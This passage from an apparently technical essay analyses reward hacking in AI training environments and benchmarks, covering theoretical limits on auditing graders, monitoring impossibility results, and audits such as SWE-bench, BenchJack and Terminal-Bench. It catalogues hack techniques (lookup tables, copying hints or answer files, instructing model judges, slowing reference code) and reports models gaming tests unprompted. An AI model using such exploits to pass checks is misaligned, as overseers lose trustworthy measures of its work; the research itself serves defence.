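This changes little for an auditor so far. If the constant hidden in OpenAI's exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is larger than $n$ for every formula with between 16 and 65,536 variables, so trying every assignment would be no slower. Converting a real grader into a formula also adds variables for the steps of its computation, so the formula can have far more variables than the answer has bits.

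All these bounds concern the worst case. SAT solvers can solve many formulas from hardware design with tens of thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure they can use. Real graders have structure too. Someone who reads the sorting grader will find the lookup table in a minute, and a tool could look for every line that assigns a reward and work backward to the inputs that reach it. NP-completeness does not imply that these methods will fail on a given grader, or even on most graders.

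The worst cases may not matter much, because training is itself a search. If the only hack in an environment is an assignment that no known program can find, a model is unlikely to find it either. An auditor should worry more about hacks that are easier for the agent to find than for the auditor. For example, the agent might open a file that contains the assignment. The agent also gets far more attempts than the auditor does.

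### What a clean sample rules out

Instead of analyzing the code, an auditor can run the current model in the environment $n$ times and check every episode. Suppose that the episodes are independent, the checker makes no mistakes, and none of the episodes is a hack. If hacks occur at a rate $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

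$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 10,000 clean episodes, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons who have seen no instance of a particular complication in more than 30 cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and call it very accurate for large samples. At 30 cases the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The 95% is how often the method produces a limit above the true rate. The probability that this environment's rate is below the limit is a different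 quantity, which also depends on how plausible different rates were before the audit.

The limit can be far too loose for training. Suppose 1 in 10,000 episodes contains a hack. An audit of 10,000 episodes would find none with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 37%. A training run of 100 million episodes would contain about 10,000 hacks, each of which the algorithm could reinforce. To be 95% confident that a run of $N$ episodes will contain fewer than one hack on average, an auditor needs $3N$ episodes without a hack.

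An average hack rate over many environments can also hide one environment with a high rate. An average of 1 in 10,000 across 1,000 equally used environments could mean that one environment has a rate of 10% and the others have none. An audit of 10,000 episodes includes about ten from that environment, and the chance that all ten contain no hacks is 35%. In training, that environment would regularly produce hacks from the first step.

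Even a tight limit lapses once training begins, because it applies only to the policy the auditor tested. The rate is $P_\pi(\mathcal{R} \setminus \mathcal{I})$ for a particular policy $\pi$, and every update changes $\pi$. Suppose that a model can't do a task as intended and hacks it once in a million attempts. An audit of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly be clean. If each update doubles the odds of a hack relative to a failure, hacks make up more than half of all attempts after 20 updates. (Real training can't start this doubling until the hack has occurred at least once, but in 100 million attempts a one-in-a-million hack should occur about 100 times.)

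Auditors can test the model again at later checkpoints, or check random episodes from throughout the run. Random checks give the same kind of limit on the average rate over the run so far, but not on the rate after the next hundred updates, when the model may have learned to use a tool it had previously ignored.

### What the training record leaves open

The auditor in these examples recognizes every hack it sees. Moya and colleagues study the reverse situation, in which developers have a complete record of the model's actions and rewards but don't know which rewarded answers are correct.

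They again assume a yes-or-no grader that never rejects a correct answer, and they hold it fixed along with the prompts, the starting model and the training algorithm. The record is as complete as possible, with every prompt, answer and reward, and the model's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step. It contains no information about correctness beyond the grader's output.

Suppose that a model in the sorting environment gives only two answers, both of which pass the tests. Answer A is the single line `return sorted(xs)`, and answer B is a ten-line sorting algorithm with no bugs. Three designers might use this environment:

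| What the designer wants | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Any function that works | Correct | Correct |
| Practice in writing algorithms | Hack | Correct |
| Short code that uses Python's own tools | Correct | Hack |

During training, A goes from 50% of the model's answers to 90%. The three designers would describe this same training record differently. The designer who wants algorithms would say hacking rose from 50% to 90%, the one who wants short code would say it fell from 50% to 10%, and the one who accepts anything that works would say there was never any hacking.

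Moya and colleagues prove the general result by induction, comparing two runs that use the same random draws but differ in which rewarded answers are correct. Both runs start from the same model, so they choose the same prompt and produce the same answer. The grader assigns the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. The two models are therefore identical at the next step and at every step after that.

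Therefore, no alarm based only on the record can distinguish an environment with hacks from one without. An alarm that goes off 30% of the time for the designer who wants algorithms also goes off 30% of the time for the designer who has no hacks to detect. Logging more quantities or training for longer doesn't change this, because the two records stay identical.

Telling the monitor that hacks exist doesn't let it identify them. The proof swaps the labels "correct" and "hack" on all the rewarded answers, as with the second and third designers in the table. Any verdict on answer A is right for one designer and wrong for the other. The monitor's chances of error in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. The proof requires only that the model sometimes produces correct answers and sometimes produces hacks.

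A developer who can't tell hacks from correct answers might still pursue the weaker goal of making hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. Moya and colleagues call this *selective control* and prove that no rule based only on the record can guarantee it. The rule must make A less likely without making B less likely if the designer wants algorithms, and B less likely without making A less likely if the designer wants short code. Because the record is the same in both cases, the rule makes the same update, which can't meet both requirements.

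This result applies to the usual penalty for straying from a reference version of the model. The penalty does limit how much the hack rate can change. If $K$ is the average divergence between the model and the reference (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then

$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{K/2},$$

where $p_H$ and $p_{H,\text{ref}}$ are their hack rates. With a reference that hacks 1% of the time and a divergence of 0.02, the model hacks at most 11% of the time. But the limit is no help if the reference already hacks often, and the penalty can pull in the wrong direction. The paper gives an example with one prompt and two rewarded answers, one correct and one wrong, and a related penalty that restores the reference's ratio between them. If the reference gives the correct answer half the time and the current model gives it 80% of the time, the penalty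 pushes the model back toward half.

Moya and colleagues also tried penalizing the size of the reward gradient in a small simulated task, and scored each run under two opposite labelings. Without the penalty, every recorded update achieved selective control under the first labeling and none did under the second. With the strongest penalty, none did under the first and fewer than a quarter did under the second, so the strength of the penalty changed which designer benefited.

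These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible labeling, including absurd ones in which a correct sorting function is a hack and a lookup table is not, so monitoring may still work in practice. A person who sees in a transcript that the agent overwrote the test file can call it a hack because they know something about what designers want. A language model used as a monitor has learned some of this in training, though it may be wrong. The theorems show that such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the rewards. Another method the paper describes groups answers by their gradients, which come from the record, but someone still has to inspect examples and label each group.

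### Adding labels from audits

An *audit* checks whether one rewarded answer is correct or a hack. There are $2^k$ possible ways to label $k$ rewarded answers, and each audit halves the number that remain, so labeling every answer would take $k$ audits. Reducing hacking can take far fewer, because the same weights produce all the answers, and an update that makes one hack less likely often affects similar ones.

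Moya and colleagues turn this into a correction to training. Let $g$ be the direction in the space of weights that raises expected reward fastest, and let $h$ be the direction that raises the probability of the audited hacks fastest. The obvious correction is to follow $g$ and subtract some multiple of $h$. But moving against $h$ may also make correct answers less likely, since they depend on the same weights. The paper therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and subtracts only what remains:

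$$u = -\lambda \left( h - \frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\, g \right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction $u$ is at right angles to $g$, so at that moment it leaves the growth of total reward unchanged. Every rewarded answer is either correct or a hack, so whatever probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

If the audits cover every hack the model produces and the correction is stronger than the pull of the reward toward hacks, hacks become rarer and correct answers become more common. Under one further condition, that the correction keeps a minimum strength $\kappa$ relative to the share of hacks, the paper also limits that share $q$ at time $t$:

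$$q(t) \le c + \big(q(0) - c\big)\, e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad c = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa},$$

where $D$ is the greatest pressure toward hacks during the run. The initial share fades away, and what remains is at most $c$. With $D = 1$ and $\lambda\kappa = 5$, that is 5%.

Auditing only some answers can replace auditing all of them. If each rewarded answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, the algorithm counts every hack it finds four times, and the estimate of $h$ is right on average. When audits are rarer, each hack found counts for more, and the estimate is noisier. The method guarantees nothing about answers that auditors never select or mistakes that they make consistently.

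Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21, and a six-digit input. With this rule, 122112 becomes 122121121221. The grader checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten are wrong, so a model that copies the hint earns the reward without doing the task. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and failed answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers each. The results on new prompts, averaged over five runs, were as follows (rounding makes some rows add up slightly wrong):

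| Training | Correct | Hacks | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| With the correction, all rewarded answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| With the correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Subtracting $h$ unchanged, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Subtracting $h$ unchanged, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

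Reward alone barely distinguished the model that nearly always copied the hint from those that nearly always did the task. Auditing a quarter of the rewarded answers took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

The labels seem to matter more than the geometry. Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ helped early on. After five rounds with full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85% with this step and 66% without it. By the end, the simpler method was at least as good.

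The experiment also made auditing easy. Its one obvious hack made up 39% of the answers at the start, so even a few dozen labels would include many examples. If a hack appears once in 10,000 episodes, auditing a quarter of the rewarded answers will usually find nothing until training has made the hack more common. The labels were also free, because they came from a program that could have been the grader. Audits are most useful when correct judgments are too expensive to obtain for every episode, and a quarter is then a lot to judge. In a run the size of Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 attempts per step, auditing a quarter of the rewarded answers would take about 3,000 expert judgments per step if half the attempts earned a reward.

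### Listing kinds of behavior

Developers could reasonably object that they only need to list kinds of behavior, such as editing the tests, storing the expected answers or redefining equality, rather than individual episodes. All $10^{4400}$ commented versions of a bad bubble sort are one kind. The language model experiment gives this objection some support, since labels on a small share of the answers suppressed nearly all copying of the hint, including in answers nobody audited.

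This does dispose of the counting argument. It doesn't remove the difficulty of knowing that the list is complete. Let $K$ be a program that outputs 1 if an episode belongs to one of the listed kinds. The list covers every hack if there is no episode with

$$G(\tau) = 1, \qquad C(\tau) = 0, \qquad K(\tau) = 0.$$

An episode passes the last two tests exactly when it is neither acceptable nor on the list, so we can combine $C$ and $K$ into a single program that outputs 1 if either of them does. The question then has the same form as the original and is NP-complete for the same reason.

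A developer could make the list complete by including a broad enough kind of behavior, such as "passing the tests without doing the task". That covers every false acceptance only because it repeats the definition, and an auditor still needs a way to tell which episodes belong to it. A narrower kind is easier to recognize, but even "storing the expected answers" has unclear cases. For example, a sorting function might use a small table to handle short lists faster and sort everything else properly.

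Lists of known hacks are still useful, because models tend to find the easiest hacks first and many of these recur across environments. Auditors can also estimate how much a list leaves out, using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next episode contains an unlisted kind of hack is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of episodes audited. Suppose 10,000 audited episodes contain 12 kinds of hack, five of which appeared only once. The estimated chance is then 5 in 10,000. Over 100 million training episodes, that would be about 50,000 hacks of kinds missing from the list, even if training never changed the policy.

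## What audits of environments have found and missed

Researchers have searched thousands of real tasks for false acceptances. Some read the graders, some recheck answers that earned full marks, and some tell a model to cheat and see whether it succeeds. Companies keep most of their training environments private, so most of these audits concern *benchmarks*, public sets of tasks that developers use to measure models. A benchmark task has the same four parts as a training environment, but developers are not supposed to train on its scores. A grader that accepts wrong answers makes a benchmark's scores misleading. The same flaw in a training environment makes the model more likely to give wrong answers.

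### Wrong repairs that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each gives the model a report of a problem and grades its repair with tests the model can't see. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these tasks accept a wrong repair.

Rajan took 49 tasks from the start of the dataset and had a language model try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. For each task, Rajan gave the model the issue, the tests that a repair had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix, and the model wrote up to three patches. When a patch passed, a program ran it and the project's fix on 6 to 12 further inputs and compared the results. Rajan counts a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the fix.

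The first version of the paper did not make this comparison and reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. On three of those 14, the only patches that passed turned out to be the project's fix, so the corrected figure is 11 tasks (22.4%).

The attacker in that test was Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan repeated it with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with part of the fix in the prompt and three times without it:

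| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Tasks where it differs on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests and the rewarded set were the same in every row, so the first column is a lower bound that rises with the attacker's skill and knowledge. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites another group's finding that 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept at least one incorrect patch.

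But a patch that behaves differently from the project's fix may still be a good repair, so some of these patches may not be false acceptances. The second column is stricter, counting a task only if the difference shows up on a case that the issue describes.

The sample is also small and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, finding 11 hackable ones would be consistent with a true rate of about 13% to 36%. An agent in training would see neither the tests nor the fix, so some of these patches would be much harder for it to find than they were for the attacker.

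Repeating the attack shows roughly how much a single run misses. With part of the fix in the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, and 35 different tasks in total. Rajan's counts imply that it hacked 21 tasks in all three runs, eight in two, and six in only one. A fourth run would probably add one or two more, by the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate for unlisted hacks. A different attacker might add many more.

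Rajan also used 134 public submissions to the benchmark to check whether ordinary models do better on hackable tasks. The submissions' pass rate was nearly 29 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the hacked tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not. Weak tests might explain only a modest part of it.

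### Wrong repairs from models that were not told to cheat

An attack shows what the tests would accept, but auditors can learn what models actually submit by rechecking answers that have already passed. Rajan rechecked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference solution on something the instructions asked for. After three reviews by models, Rajan counted only 12 patches as wrong, or 0.9% of the 1,344.

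*TestJack* (2026) also audits passing runs. For each one, it generates tests for requirements that the patch might violate and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. It refuted 43.5% of the passing runs it examined on DeepSWE, according to Rajan.

The two audits' different models and runs seem unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9% and 43.5%. The 542 patches that behaved differently make up 40% of Rajan's sample, close to TestJack's 43.5%. So the auditors may largely agree about how the patches behave but disagree about which differences make a patch wrong. Running more code would not settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the designer would accept.

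### Correct repairs that fail the tests

The best-known audit of SWE-bench Verified is about the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the problems the company audited. It audited 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems:

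| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests load a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to use that name. The first two rows are false rejections and account for 75 of the 82 faulty problems, or at least 15% of the whole benchmark.

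This audit was unlikely to find many false acceptances, because OpenAI selected only tasks that o3 did not pass consistently. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it consistently. Others have nevertheless cited the 59.4% as evidence of false acceptance. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions, which is the reverse of what OpenAI found.

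The benchmark had already been reviewed in 2024, when three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept the best 500. *RoboBugBench* points out that the reviewers checked only whether tests wrongly reject valid repairs. They missed dozens of these errors, and they did not look for tests that wrongly accept invalid repairs.

False rejections can also change which skills earn the reward. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on this task would reward a model for remembering the original fix and give it nothing for a correct solution that lacked the parameter.

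### Repairing the tests

Adding a test to correct a false acceptance can introduce a false rejection. Rajan tried to automate such corrections for eight hackable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests meant to reject a known wrong patch. A program then ran each test on the project's own fix and discarded any that the fix failed. Finally, a model judge assessed whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patch.

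The project's own fix failed 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, often because the test used a wrong file path or contradicted the documented behavior. Adding those tests to the grader would have made it reject correct fixes.

The judge was not much better. In a run without the filtering step, it marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on the incorrect patches, only one task had been repaired. In the run with the filter, the judge marked five tasks as repaired and running the tests confirmed two, although a bug in Rajan's software had aimed many of those tests at patches other than the intended ones.

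A later version of the procedure runs each test instead of relying on a judge, and keeps the test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public collection of training data. Each test is certain to block the patch it was written for, but other wrong patches may still pass.

Experts with more time have the same trouble. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, and its developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, and it hacked 23. One of its patches was a table of 16 tested queries and their answers, like the lookup table in the sorting example.

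### Faults that affect every task at once

The faults described so far are in individual tasks. A benchmark also has software that starts the tasks, runs the tests and collects the scores, and a fault in that software can let the same hack earn reward on every task.

Wang and colleagues built an agent called BenchJack to look for such faults. It reads a benchmark's code, lists suspected flaws, and writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions that would be available to a model. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack's programs earned near-perfect scores. Wang and colleagues counted 219 flaws of eight types:

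| Type of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader are not separated | The submitted solution runs inside the program that scores it |
| The agent can reach the answers | A file on the agent's machine lists them |
| The grader runs what the agent wrote | The grader executes an answer as code |
| The answer can influence a model judge | The answer contains instructions to the judge |
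| The matching is too loose | An answer passes if it contains the right keywords |
| The checks leave out part of the task | The task asks for C code, but the tests never run it |
| The grader trusts a report that the agent can alter | The grader reads test results from a machine the agent has changed |
| The agent has more access than it needs | The network connection is unrestricted |

Some of the examples come from an earlier Berkeley agent, which found 45 working exploits in 13 benchmarks, according to a blog post by moogician. In WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, it found the answers to all 812 tasks in a readable file.

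A near-perfect score from an exploit shows that almost every task in a benchmark rewards at least one episode in which the agent does none of the work. It doesn't show how often a model would produce such an episode. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, for example, copied the answer from the project's history in about a quarter of its SWE-bench runs. Its developers had reported a score of 81.4%, and the corrected score was 76.2%, so the model could evidently solve most of the copied tasks on its own.

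Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affect every task are often design decisions and hard to patch. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of patches and attacks, BenchJack could no longer hack any task in WebArena or in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, though there may be flaws it did not find.

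An audit that looks for ways to score without doing the task can also miss a grader that doesn't check for damage. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) covers agents that do the assigned task but change something else too. For example, a user reported that one WorkArena grader for deleting a record would accept an agent that also deleted unrelated records. Developers generate many tasks from one template, so a flaw in its grader affects all of them.

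### Terminal-Bench 2.0 after careful review

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a good test of whether these benchmarks needed more careful review. It has 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server or recover lost files. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the developers had an adversarial agent try to cheat on all of them. Laboratories and data vendors told the developers that these were some of the best environments they had seen.

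Four later audits looked for faults in different ways:

| Audit | Method | Result, out of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| jonathanpgabor | A model reads each task, its solution and its tests | 15 flagged, of which 2 were false alarms and 3 unresolved |
| Zhong and colleagues | Three models try to cheat without seeing the tests | 13 hackable |
| Wang and colleagues | BenchJack attacks the software that runs the tasks | Nearly all hackable |
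| Buchanan and colleagues | Models and maintainers examine tasks, past runs and user reports | 28 in need of repair |

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions, then reviewed the 15 lowest-rated tasks by hand. In the worst of them, the agent was supposed to find lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files were in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so the agent could pass by copying them instead of merging anything. In another task, the reference solution violated the instructions but still passed the tests.

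Opus 4.5 did not exist when the developers did their own review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found many defects in two other benchmarks that experts had reviewed, and it puts the cost of this kind of audit at under $15 for 50 complex tasks with five models.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, attacked 1,968 tasks from five collections, including this one, and found hacks for 323 of them, or 16%. A model judge decided which passing attempts were hacks. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand in the first 49 hackable environments and found no mistakes. Many tasks could be hacked in several unrelated ways. One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and different attacks faked the software packages, the running program or the tool that reports the resolutions. Blocking one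 of these hacks leaves the other two in the rewarded set.

Human reviewers who spend three hours on a task will mostly read that task's instructions and tests. BenchJack attacked what all 89 tasks share, which may explain why the reviewers missed a fault that affects nearly all of them.

The count of 28 tasks in the last row comes from the benchmark's own maintainers, who announced repairs to all 28 in version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they found the faults and sort them into three overlapping kinds. In 57% of the tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. In 29%, the limits on memory, disk space or time were too tight for a correct solution to finish reliably.

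The remaining kind, in 43% of the tasks, arose because the tasks depended on software packages, websites or other outside resources that later changed, so no review before release could have caught it. An environment's rewarded set can change even if nobody edits the environment, because other people control some of its transition rules.

Most of these repairs seem to have removed false rejections. Scores generally rose, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12 points in one setup. Some false acceptances remain. Rajan replayed 142 passing runs from the version 2.0 leaderboard, compared the results with reference solutions, and found that four were wrong. Version 2.1 fixes none of the faults that let them pass.

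Buchanan and colleagues also compared their automated auditor's flags with the final list of repairs. The auditor caught 71.4% of the repaired tasks, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were on the list. These percentages are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, of which 20 were on the list, and eight repaired tasks missed. They probably overstate the auditor's accuracy, because it helped to produce the list.

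It is unclear how well these results generalize to other benchmarks, because quality varies so much. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used models to audit 168 benchmarks. It reports major problems in 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

### Audits of training environments

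A few audits cover environments or data that developers have used for training. Rajan ran an attacker against 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public set of coding environments for reinforcement learning. Sixteen tasks gave usable results, and wrong patches passed on two to four of them. The count is uncertain because the attacker described its patches on two tasks as following the same strategy as the original fix, so they may have been correct, and Rajan's software had not saved the full patches needed to check.

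Rajan also examined training data directly. The coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B learned by imitating 5,016 recorded attempts, which its developers kept because the resulting patches passed the tests. This was not reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts the model imitated. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, all with different text from the reference fix, and found that 169 behaved differently from it on a case the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong. A second reviewer agreed about 56 of those and added 32 others, but no person labeled any of the patches.

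Some of these patches look like deliberate cheating. One detected the random numbers that the tests would use and returned stored answers. Others were ordinary mistakes, such as a module that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The rate was lower in newer training data from Nvidia, where nine of 384 repairs were wrong, mostly because they were incomplete. Two of the nine passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes the original programmers had made at the same time, so a patch could earn the reward without addressing the issue.

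These rates measure only what particular agents did, and are far below the 57.8% that Sonnet 5.5 reached when told to cheat.

Automatically generated environments also contain some impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited synthetic websites for training agents, sampling 120 environments and 720 tasks for each way of building them. In the unrepaired environments, 12.4% of tasks had passed an internal check but were infeasible. After automated repairs, the share was 2.3%. Any reward the grader gives for an attempt at one of these tasks is a false acceptance.

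The most important evidence about commercial training comes from Anthropic, where staff had been building environments faster than the company's systems could check them. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required environment owners to test and fix their work. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and returned each one to training only after it was fixed.

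This 10% includes broken tasks and misconfigured software as well as reward hacking, and Anthropic doesn't say how many environments had each problem. It also doesn't say how often the model had used the flagged environments, or how many hacks it had already learned from them. The figure is much vaguer evidence about rewarded sets than Rajan's. But it describes environments that a leading company was using to train its models, after an automated review that was supposed to cover them all.

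Anthropic separately reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how often this happened. The reviewers' habit would be understandable if Anthropic's tools raised as many false alarms as the Terminal-Bench auditor, where about three flags in seven led to no repair. Some of the 80 hackable environments that Anthropic later used for its experiment on deliberate reward hacking had gone undetected until monitoring caught a model hacking them during a real training run.

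### How many known flaws a search finds

The number of flaws an audit finds doesn't show how many it missed. One way to estimate that is to test the auditor on environments with known flaws.

EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems whose graders accept 26 types of exploit. Hints in the problem descriptions make it possible to deduce the exploits. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not told to look, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Training mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find.

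These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would presumably do better. But the result shows that a model may miss most flaws in an environment even when it could discover all of them from what it can see. It also shows that two models with the same ability to find hacks can differ greatly in how often they use them, so an ordinary run with a well-behaved model is a poor way to look for flaws.

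Much higher detection rates need careful interpretation. The earlier Berkeley agent detected all 50 flaws in a catalog of known problems, but moogician explains that it did so only after its developers had repeatedly improved it on that catalog. EleutherAI's models, by contrast, had not seen the types of exploit in their test.

Environments with planted hacks, which Roth and colleagues call hack-verifiable, offer a more general way to run such tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the idea from text games to command-line tasks, where all the agent's actions pass through software that detects the planted hacks.

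Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an auditor plants 20 flaws in a set of environments, and a search finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the search found 35% of each kind, so there are about 40 real flaws and 26 are still hidden. The assumption is doubtful, since people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If real flaws are harder to find, there are more than 40.

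Recognizing a hack in a transcript is a separate skill from finding one. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published 3,632 recorded hacks from the same project as the audit of 1,968 tasks, and tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell them from honest solutions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest solutions, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. The attackers had been told to cheat and often said so, so a model that came upon the same hack by accident might leave fewer clues.

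A searcher's findings also depend on what it can read. In one task from KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, the score is the speed of the submitted program relative to a reference program. Zhong and colleagues report that attackers with access to the grader's code twice found a way to raise the score by slowing the reference down. Attackers without that access never found this method in 49 attempts, although they could have worked it out from the scoring formula.

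Even an attacker that can read everything looks for ways to avoid work, so it can miss wrong outputs that a grader accepts but that save no work. Rajan therefore tested graders without an attacker, by damaging the reference solution's output for a scientific task in a known way, such as adding noise or multiplying every number by a constant, and submitting the result. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows in each table and its minimum value, so it gave full marks to an output whose other values were missing. Sonnet 5.5 had not hacked any of these five tasks in one attempt at each, and a more persistent version, given an hour per task, hacked none of the four it finished.

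## Whether an environment can reward only what was intended

Most of the graders in those audits ran a submission on a few examples or checked a few values in its output. A proof checker instead verifies an argument that covers every possible case. Formal proof is therefore the best counterexample to the claim that every environment rewards something its designer would reject.

### A grader that covers every case

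When Lean grades a model's proof, it expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one. If the kernel accepts every step, the reward is 1. The grader only has to check the proof that the model submits, which is easier than determining whether a proof exists. No algorithm can do that for every mathematical statement.

A designer could put the sorting task in this form. The model would submit a function $f$ together with a proof that, for every list $xs$,

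$$f(xs) \text{ is in ascending order} \quad \text{and} \quad f(xs) \text{ is a rearrangement of } xs.$$

The lookup table, the bubble sort that stops after two passes, and the function that fails only on [8, 6, 7] can't earn this reward, because the statement is false for each of them. But the task becomes much harder, since the model has to prove its function correct as well as write it. A weak model that used to succeed in four of 16 attempts might now succeed in none, and then it would learn nothing.

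If the designer forgets to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, a program that always returns an empty list, as GenProg's did, earns the reward again, this time with a valid proof. The environment rewards almost exactly the valid proofs of whatever formal statement the designer wrote.

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting machine-checked proofs, gives a short example:

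$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement is false, so an environment that used it would have no valid proof to reward.

Other mistakes make a task too easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the smallest period of a pattern. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than this period was also a period, but its definition always counted 0 as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof by contradiction solved the problem without using the intended mathematics. Lean's arithmetic causes similar mistakes, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 = 0) and division by zero gives zero.

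Ammanamanchi's group ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical confirmation of a fault, such as a counterexample. These figures don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many of the warnings may be harmless. The checks also can't show whether a statement matches what a mathematician meant.

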